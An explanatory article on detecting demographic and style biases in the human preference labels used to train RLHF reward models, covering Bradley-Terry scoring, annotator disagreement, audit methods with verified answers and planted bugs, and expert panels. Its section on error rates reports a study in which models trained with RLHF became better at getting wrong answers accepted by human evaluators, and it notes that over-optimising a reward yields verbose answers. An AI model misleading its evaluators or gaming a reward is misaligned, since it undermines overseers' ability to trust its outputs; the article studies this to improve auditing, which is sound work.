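# Detecting Demographic and Style Biases in the Human Preference Labels Used to Train Reward Models

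## Preference labels, reward models and what counts as bias

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answer is better. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text, because predicting text well does not by itself make a model helpful or truthful. The people who judge, called annotators, are paid contractors, experts, or members of the public who vote on a website. A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt an annotator preferred. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such labels to give any answer a numerical score, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

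A consistent pattern in the labels, such as a preference for long answers or against a dialect, can become part of what developers reward. Detecting such patterns requires statistics, but also judgment about which ones are faults, since some simply reflect what people prefer.

### From one choice to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example of a preference label from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of answers from many language models. The question was who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A single choice doesn't show which of these properties led to the preference.

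Most reward models turn choices into scores through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score *r*, and that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The gap equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and influences on a choice add up on that scale. Adding five to every score would not change the predicted choices, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt. The formula also cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists among the ways real human choices violate it.

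Training maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices. The loss for each label is −ln σ(*r*<sub>w</sub> − *r*<sub>l</sub>), where *r*<sub>w</sub> is the score of the winning answer and *r*<sub>l</sub> the score of the losing one. This loss pushes the two scores apart, but less strongly as the winner's lead grows. Its slope is 0.5 in magnitude when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the model gives the winner a probability of 0.88.

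*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, all from one person reading one prompt. Pairs from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled them into the training data as separate examples. An auditor who only counts pairs will overstate how much independent judgement a dataset contains.

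During training, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the score is an imperfect measure of quality and optimising too hard for it produces answers that score well without being good. Liu and colleagues mention overly verbose answers as one result. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, skips the separate reward model but trains on the same preference pairs. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can often replace the human choice, but no such check exists for tone, advice and most open-ended writing.

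### Prompts, answers and labels

A preference dataset has three sources of variation. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write them as a product:

$$\Pr(\text{prompt}) \times \Pr(\text{two answers} \mid \text{prompt}) \times \Pr(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt, answers})$$

Someone chooses or writes a prompt, one or more language models produce answers, and an annotator picks one. Only this last step reflects the annotator's judgement, even in datasets where the annotators also write the prompts.

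The other two factors can look like a human leaning. Suppose a developer pairs a strong model with a weak one, and the strong model also writes longer answers. Longer answers will then win most comparisons, even if every label is correct.

A dataset can also reveal preferences only about features that differ between the paired answers. If both answers in every pair take the same position on an issue, no analysis of the labels will uncover a preference about it. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM with another dataset, Community Alignment, whose annotators were also told to start conversations about values. The paired answers in PRISM differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all, while those in Community Alignment differed in content, such as practical steps versus advice on mindset. The researchers attribute this to how each team produced its answers.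 PRISM sampled from 21 models, whereas the Community Alignment team asked a single model for four answers with diverse values. So when an audit finds no preference about a feature, the first thing to check is whether the paired answers ever differed in it.

### Noise, bias and taste

Take two answers that are equally good by whatever standard the labels ought to meet. Annotators with no leaning would choose the longer one half the time. Now let a fifth of the labels come from people whose working conditions raise their chance of picking the longer answer from 0.50 to 0.65. The share of labels that favour the longer answer becomes 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.53. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this arithmetic to explore what distress among annotators might do to labels. That particular cause is still a hypothesis, but the sum works for any leaning.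 With independent labels, an auditor would usually see shares in these ranges:

| Number of labels | 95% range of the observed share |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.43 to 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 to 0.54 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.529 to 0.531 |

The scatter around 0.53 is random noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce the systematic bias, which is the gap between 0.53 and 0.50. A hundred labels are too few to distinguish that bias from chance, while a million would give a developer a very precise estimate of 0.53 when the correct value is 0.50.

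The shift is about 0.12 in score on the Bradley-Terry scale. That is small for one pair, but it can recur across thousands of pairs, and optimisation can magnify it. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, at the theoretical optimum of RLHF, a score advantage Δ*r* multiplies the odds of producing the favoured answer by e<sup>Δr/λ</sup>, where λ is the strength of the drift penalty. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 would more than triple those odds.

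Annotators who share a vendor, a training session and a schedule may share errors, which would make the ranges in the table too narrow. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within groups, the effective number of independent judgements falls to about 48. Nobody has measured this correlation directly among RLHF annotators, so the example only illustrates how large the effect could be.

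Collecting more labels does not resolve differences of taste. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer a short answer to some question and 40% firmly prefer a detailed one. More labels will give a more precise estimate of the 60% but won't reduce the disagreement. The Bradley-Terry model scores the short answer 0.41 higher for everyone. It would do the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer 60% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) interprets the randomness in the formula as coming from annotators' individual biases. On that reading, differences between people go into the same term as carelessness. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that pairwise choices alone do not reveal which hidden types of annotator produced them, and that identifying the types requires rankings of three or more answers.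 Asking the same people twice also helps. In the example, people with firm tastes would repeat their choice every time, while the nearly indifferent ones would repeat it only 52% of the time.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain most disagreement between annotators. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets and found opposed preferences in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then sorted samples of these pairs by cause. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes, and the researchers' own sorting agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6), so the percentages are rough. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025)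 puts the share of disagreements that are pure annotation error below a quarter, and notes that major public preference datasets keep only one annotator's label or a single consensus label per pair. Anyone auditing such a dataset therefore can't see where annotators disagreed.

Some labels may not record any preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a PRISM annotator who rated the same reply to the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In 683 cases across PRISM, the same person rated a near-identical item twice, and in 136 of those cases the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

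An auditor cannot assume that unreliable labels are random noise that cancels out. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the 13-point gap might be an artefact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

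### Who judges, what they judge, and how it is written

People use "demographic bias" for two separate problems. The first is that annotators of different ages, countries or politics may choose differently between the same two answers, and the annotator pool may not resemble the target population, meaning the people whose preferences the labels ought to represent. An auditor checks for this by holding the answers fixed and comparing annotators. If the pool is unrepresentative, reweighting can partly correct for it.

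The other problem is whether an answer loses because it uses a particular language or dialect, or because it mentions a particular social group. To test for this, the auditor keeps the same annotators and changes the answer. Even a perfectly representative pool of annotators can mark a dialect down. The two problems can occur independently, so a clean result on one is no evidence about the other. Some datasets barely allow this second test. More than 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so there is little evidence of how those contractors judged text in other languages.

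Preference labels have a style bias if some property of the writing, such as length, headings, tone or confidence, raises an answer's chance of winning by more than it adds to the quality the labels should record. On Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, Movva and colleagues found that Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher at equal length. They describe this as a correlation. Annotators can also share a general style preference while differing in individual taste about the same feature. Zhang and colleagues point out that annotators favour long answers in aggregate, but individuals frequently disagree about how long an answer should be.

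### What the label ought to track

Whether the Arena result is a bias depends on what the votes are used to measure. If they are meant to record what visitors like to read, a preference for headings is a fact about visitors, but it is a bias if a developer uses the same votes as evidence of accuracy and headings win votes without making answers more accurate.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three purposes that labels can serve. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. Under the evidence model, annotators provide information about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or a community's views. Under the authority model, a representative group of people has standing to decide how the system should behave, and their judgements count because of who they are.

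| Model | The label ought to track | Suitable annotators | A dissenting label is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' judgement | People who reproduce it well | An error that designers may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | The fact | People with relevant knowledge | Probably an error, unless the majority is wrong |
| Evidence about views | The spread of views in a community | A representative sample, or good judges of the community | Data about a minority |
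| Authority | What the population decides | A random, representative group | A valid vote |

Suppose both answers to the question about the South African president correctly name Ramaphosa, but only one adds a caveat to check a recent source, and an annotator picks the answer without it. If the designers' guidelines ask for such caveats, the label is an error under the extension model. As evidence of who the president is, the label is worthless because both answers are right, but if annotators kept picking answers without the caveat in similar pairs, that would be a style bias. As evidence of what users want, or as a vote, the label is good data, and an auditor who deleted it would introduce a bias.

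Which model of annotation applies also determines which demographic findings matter. Coyne argues that an unrepresentative pool is not a defect under the extension model, where the aim is to match the designers' judgments. Under the authority model it is close to the worst defect possible, because the pool's authority to decide rests entirely on its being representative. For facts about harm, a wide range of annotators helps because people in different situations notice different harms.

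Real projects seldom fit these categories neatly. Coyne classes InstructGPT under extension, and Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Yet the instructions asked annotators to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose standards to apply. Coyne suspects that such wording leaves some annotators guessing at company policy while others report their own view. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a related problem in which one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Because each person answers consistently, repeating the question will not reveal the difference.

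High agreement between annotators is also weak evidence that labels are unbiased. Agreement is desirable under the extension model and on questions of fact, but near-unanimity would be a warning sign where the label should reflect a divided population. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This rate does not seem to result from their screening test, which rewarded agreement with the researchers' own labels, since a separate group hired from the same vendors without the test agreed 77.3% of the time.

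Coyne advises splitting annotation by subject, using evidence about facts for accuracy, evidence about community views for offensiveness, authority for political controversy, and extension for style, perhaps mixed with evidence of what customers like. The choice for style rests partly on a company's property rights in its product, an argument not everyone will accept. The split is sensible for an audit even without that argument, because a single "overall preference" label mixes several targets and gives the auditor nothing definite to measure against.

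### The order of an audit

An audit starts by specifying what the preference labels should reflect, for which prompts, and on whose behalf. If the developer never wrote this down, the auditor has to state an assumption and report the results as conditional on it.

The next step is to obtain a reference standard, which is a judgement or measurement of that target made independently of the labels. For a factual question, it can be a verified answer. For the designers' judgement, it can be a set of cases they labelled themselves. For a population's views, it can be the views of a representative sample.

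Then the auditor tests whether the labels differ from the reference in a consistent direction, using error margins that account for annotators who share a vendor and pairs from the same ranking.

The last step is to identify the source of a real departure. It may be the annotators, the instructions, or the way the developer paired the answers, and each needs a very different remedy. For example, replacing the annotators will not fix a dataset in which the better model always wrote the longer answer.

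## Checking labels against verified answers

A verified answer is the easiest reference standard to defend. If one of two answers is provably right and the other wrong, an auditor can count how often annotators chose the right one. To test for style bias, the auditor compares annotators' accuracy on pairs where only the right answer has a given style feature with their accuracy on pairs where only the wrong answer has it.

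### Building the pairs

The auditor starts with questions that resemble those in the dataset but have checkable answers, such as arithmetic problems with known solutions, programming tasks with software tests, or reading questions with an answer key. The auditor collects several answers to each question, checks them, and keeps pairs in which exactly one is right. Both answers in a pair should come from the same model where possible, because annotators might otherwise pick the right one by recognising a model's writing style.

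Annotators compare the pairs without seeing the solution, the test results or the names of the models. The auditor randomises the order of the answers and mixes these pairs with ordinary ones, so that annotators judge them as they would any others.

Annotators in the audit also need the same time and tools they had when they made the original labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models trained on labels from three annotation set-ups. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points over the starting model. Extra guidance on each pair brought the gain to 1.1 points. When annotators also had to look up facts with a search engine and have code executed, the gain was 3.2 points. Benchmark scores are indirect evidence of label accuracy, but an audit that gave annotators better tools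 than they originally had would probably overstate the accuracy of the original labels.

Finally, the auditor measures the style feature in both answers. For length, it helps to set a minimum difference, such as 20% more words, and to group closer pairs separately. Pairs in which both answers are right are also worth keeping for a check described below.

### One accuracy figure, two accuracies

Suppose an audit of 1,000 pairs gives these invented results:

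| | Pairs | Right answer chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer is longer | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Wrong answer is longer | 600 | 390 | 65% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 730 | 73% |

An auditor who looked only at the overall 73% would conclude that the labels are noisy but usable, and would miss the 20-point gap. The overall figure also depends on how often the right answer is the longer one. If it had been longer in 80% of pairs, the same annotators would have scored 81%.

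Counting wins for the longer answer isn't enough either. The longer answer was right in only 400 of the 1,000 comparisons, but it won 550 (340 when it was right and 210 when it was wrong). The win count alone looks like a mild preference.

If the choices are independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 5 points. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, it would be about 16 points, so this kind of audit needs hundreds of pairs, and more if a few annotators judged most of them.

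Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing audits, because accuracy has less room to move near 100%. On the log-odds scale the auditor can separate the two influences. Let *c* be the contribution of being correct and *s* the contribution of being longer. Length helps the right answer in the top row and hurts it in the row below:

$$c + s = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73 \qquad c - s = \ln\frac{0.65}{0.35} = 0.62$$

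Adding the two equations and halving gives *c* = 1.18, and subtracting them and halving gives *s* = 0.56. Length therefore influences annotators almost half as much as correctness does. If the two influences add as the equations assume, annotators should prefer the correct answer in 76% of pairs of equal length, and the longer of two equally correct answers 64% of the time. The auditor can test both predictions on the pairs set aside earlier.

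The gap might still have another cause. Perhaps the wrong answers in the 400 pairs contained cruder mistakes than those in the 600. The remedy is to write the same right and wrong answers in several styles and combine them. RM-Bench, a set of test pairs for reward models, has this design. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report accuracy on it for many reward models, and the same equations give the contributions in the last two columns:

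| Reward model | Style favours right answer | Same style | Style favours wrong answer | Correctness (*c*) | Style (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% | 1.31 | 1.15 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.67 | 0.81 |

These results are for models, not people, but they show why the choice of scale matters. On the log-odds scale, the contribution of style is only modestly smaller for the newer Skywork model than for INF-ORM, at 0.81 compared with 1.15. The gap between the two style conditions shrinks much more, from 38 points to under 11, mostly because the Skywork model recognises correct answers better. Style could still decide pairs in which correctness is hard to see.

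For all three models, the additive formula predicts accuracy in the same-style condition to within 1.5 points. It doesn't work for an older 8B Skywork model, which scored lower when style favoured the right answer (70.5%) than when the styles matched (74.2%). A simple preference for more elaborate answers would not explain this result.

### When the reference is wrong

Answer keys contain mistakes, and software tests can pass a faulty program or fail a sound one. Let *a* be the rate at which annotators agree with the reference, *t* their true accuracy, and *e* the share of pairs in which the reference names the wrong answer. Annotators agree with the reference when both are right or both are wrong:

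$$a = t(1-e) + (1-t)e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{a-e}{1-2e}$$

If the reference in the example is wrong for a random 5% of pairs, the corrected accuracy is (*a* − 0.05)/0.9, where *a* is the measured accuracy. The correction raises 85% to 88.9% and 65% to 66.7%, which widens the gap from 20 to about 22 points. Random errors pull every accuracy towards 50%, so an auditor who ignores them will usually understate both the annotators' skill and their bias.

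The formula ignores the fact that when the reference marks the wrong answer as correct, the pair is also in the wrong row of the table. Moving those pairs to the other row gives 89.3% and 66.8% here, so skipping this step makes little difference. With two rows of equal size, though, the gap would have stayed at exactly 20 points, so the full calculation is worth doing.

Errors in the key that correlate with style are more serious, because they can make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose the key wrongly favors the longer answer in 40 of the 400 pairs in the top row. Annotators often choose the shorter answer in these pairs, and the auditor wrongly marks them as mistaken. Correcting the key raises the gap to about 26 points. Now suppose the key instead wrongly favors the shorter answer in 60 of the 600 pairs in the lower row. Annotators choose the longer answer in about 51 of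 these, and the auditor mistakes those correct choices for bias toward length. The true gap is then about 14 points.

Such errors are plausible. For example, an automatic checker may fail to find the final result in a long answer, and a short list of software tests can miss the same bugs as the annotators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared programmers' verdicts on programs with the programs' test results. The verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with passing the two simplest tests for each task but only 0.49 with passing the full set, which averaged 34 tests. An auditor who used the two simple tests as the reference would probably have overrated the programmers' accuracy.

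Researchers usually estimate the error rate *e* by carefully rechecking a random sample from each row. Rechecking only the pairs where annotators and the key disagree is less work, but it inflates the annotators' accuracy because it can only turn their apparent mistakes into successes.

### Developers judging code

Code is a natural place to run this kind of audit because tests can settle which program works. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, asked 18 software developers to compare pairs of programs, with three developers on each pair. The majority verdict counted, and a tie earned half a point. The published scores and tie margins also allow a calculation of how often the developers were right when they did choose:

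| Property | Reference | Pairs | Score | Ties | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Software tests | 660 | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | Count of processor instructions | 352 | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | Automatic code analyser | 207 | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The developers rarely preferred the vulnerable program, even though the security score looks close to guessing. In about three-quarters of pairs, they saw no difference. This is still a problem for a preference dataset because many labelling forms require a choice. Annotators who can't see a difference in substance have to choose on some other basis, and style is the most visible one.

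The developers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They reported "very high" confidence more often about security (19%) than about efficiency (11%), even though they scored much lower on security. Haste does not obviously explain the low scores, since developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task.

The 84.9% for correctness may overstate how well developers find bugs, because in every pair the right program was written by a human and the wrong one by a language model. A developer who could recognise machine-written code would have done well without finding any bugs. The researchers also removed all comments from the code, which took away a style feature that might have misled people. When they restored the comments for two models trained to judge code, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Repeating this comparison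 with developers would directly test for a style bias. The programs also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are best read as a historical baseline rather than an estimate for code from current models.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BigCodeArena*, let people run model-written programs before voting on them. Visitors to a public site gave two anonymous models a task, tried both results, and chose between them. The site showed the results only when both programs had finished, so that a faster model gained no advantage. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which the code had run.

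They compared the ranking of models that these votes produced with the ranking on BigCodeBench, a benchmark that uses software tests, and found a correlation of 0.43, but they did not score the votes themselves against tests. The correlation is weak evidence for or against the labels, because BigCodeBench covers only Python, whereas 36% of the site's prompts concerned web design, and with at most ten models a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Two experts who relabelled 470 of the sessions agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, but this measures agreement between people, not whether the votes were correct. Many of the disagreements involved two programs that both ran and differed in how they handled input or error messages, so testing whether the programs worked would not have settled them.

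### Planted errors

For many kinds of question, natural mistakes are too rare or too hard to verify, so an auditor can instead add a mistake to a good answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI with code written by ChatGPT. Contractors added a subtle bug to an answer, then described the bug as if they had found it during a code review. The researchers also asked them to confirm that a critic, a language model that writes comments on errors, missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

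The researchers planted bugs because they wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks with no existing standard of correctness. Many ordinary answers have no serious faults, and contractors may overlook the faults in others. The person who plants a bug knows where it is. Contractors who compared critiques of the code also agreed with one another more when they had a description of the bug. This is the reason to withhold the description in an audit of labels, since the original annotators had no such help.

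Other contractors from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training labels then reviewed the code with the planted bugs. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than the critic models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in specialist knowledge, then to the difficulty of the bugs.

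McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were more severe on average and harder to catch than bugs that annotators had already reported in ordinary work. This comparison is biased because the reported bugs were all ones that people could find. Even so, because planted bugs differ from natural ones, accuracy on planted errors is not an estimate of accuracy across a dataset.

Planted errors are better suited to comparisons. An auditor can put the same error into a short and a long version of an answer, pair each with an intact answer, and see whether annotators miss the error more often in the long version. The method also doesn't require a full answer key. To check a preference label, the auditor only needs to know that the damaged answer is worse than the original, even if the original may not be correct.

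The same study also checked labels already in use. The researchers ran a critic on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had rated "flawless". Where the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique in hand, and in 24% of those cases they judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second annotators rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% applies only to answers the critic had flagged, and critics sometimes invent bugs, which could mislead reviewers too. Still, the result suggests that a second annotator working without a critique misses many of the errors the first one missed.

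### Citations that do not support the claim

Even when a question is too open-ended to have an answer key, an auditor can check parts of an answer, such as whether a cited web page supports the claim it is cited for. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Search Arena*, a study of models that search the web. They collected about 12,000 votes between pairs of answers. For roughly 800 conversations, they had a language model split the answers into claims and compare each claim with its cited page. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes.

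Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If voters had been checking the sources, irrelevant citations should have helped an answer little or not at all. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though this doesn't rule out a modest penalty.

The result fits the idea that people reward answers that look well sourced, but it is a correlation. Models that cite more pages may also write better answers in other respects. The relevance labels are also imperfect, because a language model assigned them. If it labeled many supporting citations "irrelevant", the two coefficients would look more alike than they should. An experiment that added irrelevant citations to otherwise identical answers would rule out other differences in quality, and a hand check of the labels would help catch the model's errors.

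### Error rates before and after RLHF

Label accuracy also depends on the source of the answers. Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from small language models (about 7 billion parameters) before and after RLHF. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators saw a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and a model's choice with its argument. They had three minutes to choose between the answers. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. Each comparison used 250 questions. Evaluators judged one model output at a time, so their judgments are not pairwise preference labels.

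RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people's judgements of them got worse. In the table, a false positive is a wrong output that the evaluator accepted as correct:

| Task and source of the reward | Errors before | Errors after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes from Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
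| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are only two options. The researchers calculated false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. It doesn't come from a few gullible evaluators either, because the error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three set-ups. The programmers even spent slightly longer on the later programs.

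The models are old and the time limits were tight, so the exact rates won't carry over to current systems. But it still matters to auditors that the same annotators can be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. If the people in the invented example were 73% accurate on an early model's answers, that figure could be too high for a later model trained on their choices. An audit therefore needs fresh pairs from each new model whose answers enter the dataset.

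### Can a right answer fairly lose?

An annotator might prefer a clear explanation with a small error over a correct answer that is nearly unreadable. If the instructions ask for an overall preference, that choice is not a mistake, so 73% accuracy does not mean that annotators made mistakes on the other 27%. Miroyan and colleagues likewise treat the preferred answer in their own data as the one that suited the user rather than the correct one.

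The objection can apply to the gap as well as the overall rate. Longer answers often explain more, so part of the 0.56 for length could reflect a fair preference for clarity. In the example, annotators chose a longer wrong answer over a shorter right one 210 times, and the table alone doesn't show whether the annotator each time valued the explanation or missed the error.

To tell whether annotators misjudged correctness or knowingly preferred the wrong answer, an auditor can ask them which answer in each pair is correct and, separately, which they would rather receive. If accuracy on the correctness question also falls when the wrong answer is longer, clarity can't justify the drop, because the question didn't ask about clarity. If the drop appears only on the preference question, the annotators knew which answer was right and chose the other one anyway. Zhuo and colleagues similarly let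 voters give separate verdicts on correctness, efficiency, ease of explanation, maintainability and design.

The severity of the error matters too. Good prose might make up for a wrong date in a long history essay, but it would hardly make up for a program that deletes the user's files. If auditors choose pairs with serious errors, it is harder to object that annotators reasonably preferred the better-written answer, but annotators will also find the test easier than ordinary labelling.

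Even a reasonable preference for the clearer answer can cause problems later, because the reward model receives only the annotator's choice, not the reason for it. If developers use the labels to reward accuracy, a preference for clear but wrong answers does the same damage whether the annotator missed the error or noticed it and chose the answer anyway.

### From checkable tasks to the rest

Most questions that developers need human labels for have no verified answer, so the value of these audits depends on whether their results also apply to those questions. There is some reason to think they do. Annotators who were swayed by length when they could have checked an answer have no obvious reason to be less swayed when they can't. Most of the "flawless" answers that McAleese and colleagues had reviewed were not code, so missed errors are not limited to programming.

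Even between checkable tasks, though, accuracy on one is a poor guide to accuracy on another. The developers in the study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues were 84.9% accurate at judging whether code worked and 59.7% accurate at judging whether it was secure. Neither figure is a sound basis for predicting how well the same people would judge legal advice or a condolence letter.

Style effects also vary in size with the type of question. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected, the coefficient for answer length was 0.33 across all prompts but only 0.16 for simple factual questions, which are the easiest to verify. Applying the factual-question estimate to the whole dataset would underestimate the length effect by about half. The larger overall effect doesn't necessarily reflect more bias, since a request for analysis may deserve a longer answer than a request for a date.

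The auditor should measure *c* and *s* separately on several kinds of checkable task and see how much they vary. If length contributes about 0.5 in mathematics, code and factual questions, the auditor can reasonably expect a similar contribution in open-ended writing. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 1.0, the auditor should report them task by task and use other methods for the open-ended part of the dataset.

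## Finding a reference for open-ended answers

Advice, essays and medical conversations have no answer key. Whether advice is good depends on facts about a person's life that the prompt leaves out, and on events that haven't happened yet. Two essays can take opposite approaches and both succeed. Medicine has more settled facts, but *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) notes that real clinical questions often omit context, and that a safe answer depends on local resources, the patient's preferences and current guidelines.

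An overall preference label covers more than the parts of an answer that can be checked individually, such as its citations or a claim the user wants confirmed, so the auditor needs a substitute for the answer key. The main candidates are a panel of experts, a rubric that splits quality into parts, an outcome measured later, and a second judgement by the same person. All of them contain errors, and the correction for an imperfect answer key is little help because it requires the reference's error rate, and there is no better standard for estimating that rate.

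### Expert panels

An expert panel is a good reference if training helps people notice qualities that other annotators miss and that the label should record. In creative writing, training makes a large difference. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports 10,920 pairwise judgements by 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training and 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI models worked from a prompt alone, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred human writing. Their odds ratio for AI text was 0.13 on writing quality, where 1 would mean no preference. General readers tended to prefer the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82.

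The trained readers also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did. On writing quality, their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One general reader's choice therefore barely predicts another's, although the average over a large group can still be precise.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that lay judges often said they chose writing because it "flows well" or was better organised and easier to follow. These are clear strengths in a set of instructions, but a novelist may interrupt the flow on purpose.

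In the same study, experts preferred human writing 82.7% of the time when the models worked from a prompt, but preferred the AI writing 62.2% of the time after the models were further trained on high-quality books. Lay judges had no clear preference in the first comparison and chose the AI writing 68.9% of the time in the second. An auditor who used lay judges as a cheap replacement for experts would have missed the experts' strong preference in the first comparison but reached the same overall verdict in the second. How much the choice of panel matters therefore depends on which models wrote the answers.

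Credentials only roughly predict what a reader rewards. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) groups readers by the features of the stories they preferred, and finds that one cluster, mostly lay readers, rewarded accessible text and rich language. It helps to ask panel members for their reasons and check whether those fit the purpose of the labels. If the labels are meant to record what general readers enjoy, an MFA panel is the wrong reference, even if its members agree with each other.

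### How large a panel

Most preference datasets have one to five judgements per pair, which is too few for a dependable reference on open-ended questions. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 members of the public rate 200 answers to 100 prompts from PRISM. One group read the answers and the other heard them in a synthetic voice. The researchers measured reliability as an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters or chance.

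A single rater had a reliability of 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. With about nine raters per answer, the reliability of the average rating reached 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. The difference between text and audio could be due to chance. If ρ is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of an average over *k* raters is:

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

| Raters per answer | Text | Audio |
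|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

By this formula, a text panel would need 13 people to reach 0.80. Experts who agree more closely would need fewer.

Reliable ratings don't guarantee reliable preference labels, though. Some of the variation in ratings comes from differences between prompts, which cancel out when someone compares two answers to the same prompt. Broukhim and colleagues also collected ratings from language models. When the models' ratings of the two answers were furthest apart, one person and the full panel rated the same answer higher on 76–78% of prompts. When the models' ratings were closest, this fell to 49–52%, about chance.

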